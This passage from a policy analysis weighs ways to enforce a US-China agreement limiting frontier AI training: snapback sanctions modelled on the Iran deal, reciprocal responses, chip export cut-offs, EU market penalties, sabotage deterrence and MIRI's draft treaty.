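Companies could weaken an agreement too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that found average compliance of only 53% with voluntary AI commitments to the White House. They also note that a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with looser rules. Trump has said he will penalise companies that build data centres outside the United States (KJZZ). That is not an arms control measure, but it could make moving harder.

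Koonin doubts that any government could maintain limits on AI development for long. He argues that nuclear restraint mainly deprived states of a weapon, whereas restraint in AI could delay better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and other benefits that many voters want. He also expects democracies to comply openly while authoritarian states treat compliance as optional.

His first argument is strong against a broad freeze but weaker against a limit on only the largest runs, since doctors and farmers could keep using and improving existing models. His second depends on inspectors being unable to check what an authoritarian state is doing, yet the Soviet Union let American inspectors live outside a missile factory for years. Koonin is right, though, that an open society reveals more without inspections. Journalists and employees might expose an American breach long before anyone in China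 felt free to report one.

### A multilateral AI body

An international AI organisation would not have to refer breaches to the UN Security Council, so it could avoid the veto that protects permanent members from sanctions. Its members could decide on penalties by majority vote, or the treaty could set penalties that take effect after an agreed finding of a breach.

The difficulty would be getting the United States and China to join. The 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy would have barred vetoes on punishing violators. The Soviet Union objected because it expected to be outvoted in a body where the United States had more allies. China might have the same worry about an AI body, and the United States might worry about being outvoted if every country had an equal vote.

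The US government does not currently want global AI rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed them, while Xi called for safety coordination between the United States and China rather than globally (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a club modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty the most feasible multilateral option. The leading countries would keep advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and stop it from spreading, while sharing some of the benefits with everyone else. This would suit the leaders because it protects their position, and it would build the accountability gap into the treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that such a club would not be enough if its members kept taking risks to get ahead.

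They also discuss an older idea, an international body that would develop the technology itself and prevent anyone else from doing so. The American experts behind a 1946 plan for atomic energy preferred this because they thought inspections alone could not provide security. Forbidding all national work above a certain level would be simpler than checking the purpose of each project. But the United States would have to hand its lead to an institution that China helped to run, so such a body is even less likely than inspections.

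Members of any such body would probably be reluctant to accuse a major power. Many would depend on American chips or Chinese models, and others would want protection or trade. Letting the organisation's staff publish findings without a member's request would help, as it did in Syria. Governments would then find it harder to avoid the evidence, but they could still decline to act on it.

### What comes from power and what comes from the institutions

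The UN Charter's drafters created the veto before the first nuclear test, so it is not a necessary part of arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption of five countries from compulsory safeguards was also a choice, based on who had tested a bomb before 1967. Negotiators writing an AI agreement could instead apply the same inspections to every member and keep monitoring in place unless a majority voted to end it.

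These changes would help less than they might seem to. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, but it could tolerate losing its council seat, just as it could tolerate American withdrawal from the INF Treaty.

That problem comes from the power of the states involved and would apply equally to AI. The United States or China could refuse inspectors, leave an agreement or retaliate against an accuser, whatever the voting rules were. Better institutions could detect a breach sooner and make it harder for other governments to ignore. To make a major power stop, those governments would also need to control something it could not easily replace, such as advanced chips or access to their markets.

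## Means of holding a major power to an AI agreement

Proposals for AI agreements usually cover detecting violations in far more detail than punishing them. *How to Catch a GPU* ends at the point where inspectors find a violation, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves how to respond as a research question. Governments would have at least five ways to penalize a violation.

| Means | Who acts | What the violator loses | Could it reach both the United States and China? | How it could fail |
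|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback | Any party that alleges a breach | Benefits it received for complying | Only if both accept the penalties in advance | Other states ignore the restored penalties |
| Graduated reciprocity | The injured side | The other side's restraint | Yes | The violator no longer wants that restraint |
| Chip supply | Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | New chips | China for now, the United States hardly at all | The violator uses its existing stock or makes its own |
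| Market access | Countries that buy AI services | A company's fines and lost sales | American companies more than Chinese ones | The company's home government retaliates |
| Sabotage | A rival's hackers or armed forces | Time and equipment | Yes, at great risk | It starts a wider conflict |

### Snapback and the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. If Iran had cheated, an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions would have needed Russian and Chinese consent. The negotiators therefore added a snapback, under which the penalties return automatically unless a vote stops them. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, reprint the clauses, which work like this:

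1. A country that took part in the deal tells the Council that it believes Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the complaint.
4. Unless the resolution passes, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are up.

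A single permanent member could thus restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, warned that other countries could use this precedent against the American veto. Sievers and Daws answer that any permanent member could have blocked the resolution that created the snapback. Any permanent member could also block a resolution creating a future snapback, so the Council could not impose one on the United States or China without that country's consent.

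The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution still gave it the right. Most of the Council disagreed, and the sanctions were not reimposed.

Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim because they had never left the agreement. They complained on 28 August 2025, citing a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). They had to act before 18 October, when the resolution containing the snapback was due to expire. They had offered to extend that deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but said Iran had not accepted.

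On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Four votes were too few to pass the resolution even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later. The UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions returned on 27 September (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). Among other things, they freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals with Iran (The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)).

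Russia and China call the European complaint "null and void". They argue that the three countries lost the right to make it by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping some sanctions. In their view, the resolution expired on schedule in October 2025, ending the UN sanctions for good. Iran repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

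Russia and China cannot end the UN sanctions on Iran by a vote, but they have prevented the UN from monitoring them. The Security Council can appoint the expert monitors only by consensus, and Russia and China rejected eight candidates in April 2026 (The National, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The committee that oversees the sanctions has no chair. On 17 September, the two countries vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate that 11 members supported (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). By October, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

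Russia has its own reasons to keep monitors away. The US government accuses it of buying Iranian ballistic missiles and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the sanctions (VOA).

Snapback therefore solved the problem of the vote, but it did not get every country to apply the result. It did not bring Iran back into compliance either. In late October 2026 inspectors still had no access to key nuclear sites (NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*). This is a poor test of the penalty, though, because American sanctions had already taken away most of what Iran gained from the deal, leaving it little to lose. Inspectors had also lost access two months before the European complaint, when Israel and the United States attacked the sites in June 2025.

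There are no UN sanctions on the United States or China for an AI agreement to restore, and neither country would vote to create any. They could use their own export controls instead. Washington might relax some of its controls on chips, and Beijing some of its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both sets of controls would return 30 days after a complaint unless an agreed panel rejected it first. Each government would impose its own penalty without depending on third countries.

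The main risk would be false complaints. Britain told the UN Security Council that a notification by one participant was enough to trigger the Iranian snapback. A government that regretted an AI deal could use the same rule to escape it on weak evidence. A panel to review complaints would help, but it would have to decide within weeks about evidence that one side might be hiding.

### Releasing the other side from a matching duty

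Under graduated reciprocity, each breach frees the injured side from a similar duty while the rest of the agreement continues. The American countermeasures under New START worked this way, but Washington had to improvise them. Negotiators could write the responses into an AI agreement in advance:

| Breach | What the other side may do |
|---|---|
| A missing notification | Withhold the same kind of notification |
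| Refusal of inspectors at one data centre | Refuse them at a similar one |
| 10,000 undeclared chips | Remove 10,000 chips from monitoring |
| A training run above the limit | Do one run of the same size |

The naval treaties of the 1930s had a version of this, though it responded to countries outside the limits. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a member that felt threatened by an outsider's shipbuilding could exceed its own limits after telling the other members, who could then expand in proportion. The 1936 treaty had a similar clause, which Britain, France and the United States used in 1938 to raise the maximum battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because Japan, which had left the system, would not say what it was building. The clause let the three countries keep some common rules, but it did not restrain Japan, which was building battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

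Baker and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps when the evidence is unclear. The suspicious side could ask for clarification, investigate one issue, or demand more intrusive checks in one place. It could then demand that the other side temporarily pause the computing cluster and impose partial penalties if that failed.

The pause could be especially useful because a matching response may come too late. In the earlier example of a 60-day training run that inspectors detected on day 30, stopping the cluster on day 35 would leave the run unfinished while the two governments argued. A guilty government would probably refuse to stop it, but the other side would learn of the refusal within days. An innocent government would lose money during the pause, so the agreement might have to compensate it for false alarms.

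Negotiators also have to decide how large the matching response should be. Suppose a breach gives the cheat an advantage of x, which it keeps even if caught. The other side detects the breach with probability p and is then allowed to gain r times as much. The cheat's average advantage is:

x × (1 − p × r)

Cheating leaves a country worse off on average only when r, the injured side's permitted gain as a multiple of the cheat's, is greater than 1 ÷ p, where p is the chance of detection. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the injured side must be allowed to gain more than twice what the cheat gained. If they catch a fifth, it must be allowed more than five times as much. Even when detection is certain, an exact match is not enough, because it leaves the cheat no worse off than before. But a large multiple makes a mistaken accusation dangerous, because an innocent country would see its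 rival build far more than the agreement allows and would want to respond.

Whether matching a violation makes sense depends on why the parties want a limit. If each mainly fears the other's lead, answering one forbidden training run with another may restore the balance. But if they fear that nobody can control a sufficiently powerful model, a second run adds to the danger, and the injured side should respond in another way, such as by withholding information or trade.

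The United States and China can each use reciprocity against the other without anyone's help. It is weakest against a violator that wants the limit to end, as Russia may have wanted with the INF Treaty.

### Cutting off chips

Third countries could also withhold chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the fast memory the chips need. Emery-Xu and colleagues count these chokepoints among the few features of AI that make it easier to govern internationally than other transformative technologies.

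An export ban stops only new chips, so its effect builds slowly. Suppose a country's computing power would normally double every year. If its suppliers stopped all chip exports to it, the country would have about 20% less computing power after 120 days than it would have had without the ban, 50% less after a year and 75% less after two. It could still finish a forbidden training run on the chips it already had.

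Suppliers could act faster if they still controlled chips after selling them. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working at full capacity. The supplier could refuse to renew the licence after a breach. The researchers acknowledge that some of these hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy. A government would also be reluctant to fill its data centres with chips that a foreign country could disable, and that risk would give it another reason to make its own chips.

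China is already reducing its reliance on imported chips, which weakens the threat of a cut-off. If it imported 80% of its new computing power, a cut-off would remove 80% of the growth in that power, but only 20% if it imported 20%. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and a penalty already in force cannot deter a new breach. Washington could regain some leverage by selling China more chips under an agreement, but those chips would make China more capable if the agreement failed.

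Chip supply is a much weaker means of pressure on Washington. American companies design the chips and make much of the equipment and software that foreign factories use. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally. If these countries withheld supplies, the United States could cut off technology their factories need or reconsider its military support. TSMC's plants in Arizona will reduce American dependence further.

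China could put more pressure on the United States with rare earths, because it refines most of the world's supply. It restricted exports of several in 2025, and that autumn the two governments agreed to suspend some of their trade restrictions on each other. This suggests that Beijing can do economic harm that Washington wants to avoid. But American companies can stockpile rare earths and open mines, so this pressure may also weaken, though perhaps slowly.

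### Penalising a company without punishing its state

Most leading AI developers are private companies that sell abroad, so a foreign government can penalise a company without imposing sanctions on its country. This gives countries without frontier models some influence over those that have them. Nuclear weapons were different in this respect, because Soviet missile factories did not depend on customers in countries such as France.

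The European Union has the most developed powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine under these powers is publicly known, which is unsurprising after only a few months.

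For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, about the price of 50,000 H100s. A company that expected to dominate the industry might pay that. Losing the European market could cost it more. If Europe provided a quarter of its sales, withdrawal would reduce its revenue by $12.5 billion a year.

The European Commission's current powers under the EU AI Act would not be enough to enforce an AI treaty. The Act requires documentation, safety measures and incident reports but doesn't limit training compute, so the Commission could not fine a company for exceeding a limit unless the EU added one to its law. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. A developer might also avoid most of the rules if it kept a model for internal research and did not sell the model or services based on it in Europe.

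Washington has also threatened to retaliate against European technology rules. In August 2025 Trump said he would impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. That December, the US trade representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions. These threats mostly concerned digital taxes and rules for online platforms, not the AI Act. But Washington could respond the same way if the Commission fined an American AI developer, and the fine could then lead to the kind of dispute between states that it was meant to avoid.

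Europe also depends on the companies it might penalise. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that European agencies had begun using ten days earlier to find flaws in their own software. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that Washington lifted the order on 1 July. They estimate that Europe has about a tenth as much operational AI computing power as the United States, so it could not quickly replace the American services it might lose in a long dispute.

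The threat of losing market access would put less pressure on Chinese developers, because they earn less in Europe and several publish their models' weights. The Commission could ban a company from offering such a model, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. A project run by the Chinese or American military would have no foreign sales to lose.

Market penalties fit best when a company has broken the rules against its government's wishes. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would need to determine whether the state had backed the violation. They suggest that a cloud provider or host government should be expected to detect and report violations on its own computers or territory before an international inspector detects them. If a government promptly reported and stopped a breach, the other parties could penalise the company and leave the agreement between the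 states intact, but they would have good reason to treat a breach the government hid as the state's own.

### The threat of sabotage

A government with no better way to stop a rival's AI project could attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that this threat already gives the major powers a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In their view, a state would hold back from seeking decisive control through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

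The attacks could start with spying and covert interference in a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, the bombing of data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

AI Frontiers' proposal for inspectors inside AI companies also relies partly on this threat. If either country refuses or later withdraws access, AI Frontiers expects that the other could slow its work by corrupting training data, attacking chips with malicious software or sabotaging key suppliers. The threat might also persuade a country to accept inspectors in the first place.

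RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr are among those who doubt that threatening to attack a rival's AI projects would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival may not see the progress that matters, especially if it comes from better algorithms rather than a larger data centre. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

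Covert attacks may not cause much delay either. A developer that saves a copy of its model every day loses a day's training in each attack, plus repair time. Doubling the length of a 60-day training run would take, for example, ten successful attacks that each caused six days of delay. The developer would look for the intruder after the first few and could move the work to another site. Bombing would cause longer delays, but neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking a war between nuclear powers.

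Iran's nuclear programme has suffered both cyberattacks and air strikes. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. The air strikes of June 2025 did far more damage, but inspectors then lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Attacks on AI laboratories could likewise destroy computers but leave the attacker less certain where the model was.

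Sabotage is therefore more believable as a way to delay a project than to restore compliance. It also undermines inspections, because a country that expects attacks will want to hide the location of its chips from inspectors, who would be collecting the information an attacker needs.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these penalties in a draft treaty. The treaty would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods.

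The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that could produce more capable models with less computation.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Members would also control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If these measures failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues compare such action to past interventions against violators of arms control and non-proliferation agreements.

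This approach is better suited to stopping a smaller country than to stopping either of the two leaders. The draft creates an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, and it aims its export controls mainly at countries that have not joined. If both council members had to agree on a penalty, neither would be likely to vote to punish itself. The injured country could still act alone, but its options would be the same as without a council.

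The limit on unmonitored chips would help against secret breaches. At the speed used earlier, 16 H100s would need almost five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which leaves plenty of time to find them. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 200 days. This is one reason the draft also restricts research.

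An open breach would be much faster. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that site could pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about seven hours, too soon for any sanctions to take effect. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving existing chips in service may make a breakout too quick. They say dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could make a breakout take a decade or more, but they chose the more permissive version, hoping that governments would find it easier to accept and people could keep using current AI.

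Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for the full agreement and propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also admit it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work. A leader who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first.

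### A bilateral core or a coalition of middle powers

MIRI's draft would start with the United States and China and add other countries later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have time to recruit others, and could offer them security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure.

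Starting with only two members also makes the rules easier to change, which matters because the limits must be updated as algorithms improve. The two members could together put enormous pressure on any other country, but they could hold each other to the agreement only through reciprocity and their own trade measures.

The alternative is for middle powers to organise themselves first. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere to pool their chips, electricity, data and researchers to build their own frontier models, so that they depend less on foreign AI and gain a say in how safely AI is developed. This would also help with enforcement, because the EU could more easily exclude an American company if Europeans had a good replacement.

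The plan relies on distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same training run. Developers have not yet shown that the newer techniques work at the scale of the largest models, and pooling data centres does not add chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect Europe to remain well behind the United States in computing power through 2030. The same techniques would help a country split a forbidden run across several sites.

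A coalition could have more influence as a supplier and customer than as a developer. If it included South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, it would control vital parts of the chip supply and a large market. It could in principle act against either the United States or China, but most of its members would find it far easier to penalise China than the United States, which protects them. China would also have little reason to accept the coalition as impartial.

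The two designs could be combined. The United States and China would negotiate the limits, and suppliers and major customers would commit in advance to imposing the same penalties on whichever country broke them. For example, the Netherlands could stop shipping chipmaking machines to the violator, while the EU suspended sales by the companies involved. Both countries would have to promise not to retaliate, but the middle powers would have good reason to doubt them.

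Taiwan would be the hardest member to include because Beijing claims it. Washington would also have to let its allies penalise American companies, though it now threatens them for doing so. It might consider this if China refused to sign without some penalty that could apply to the United States.
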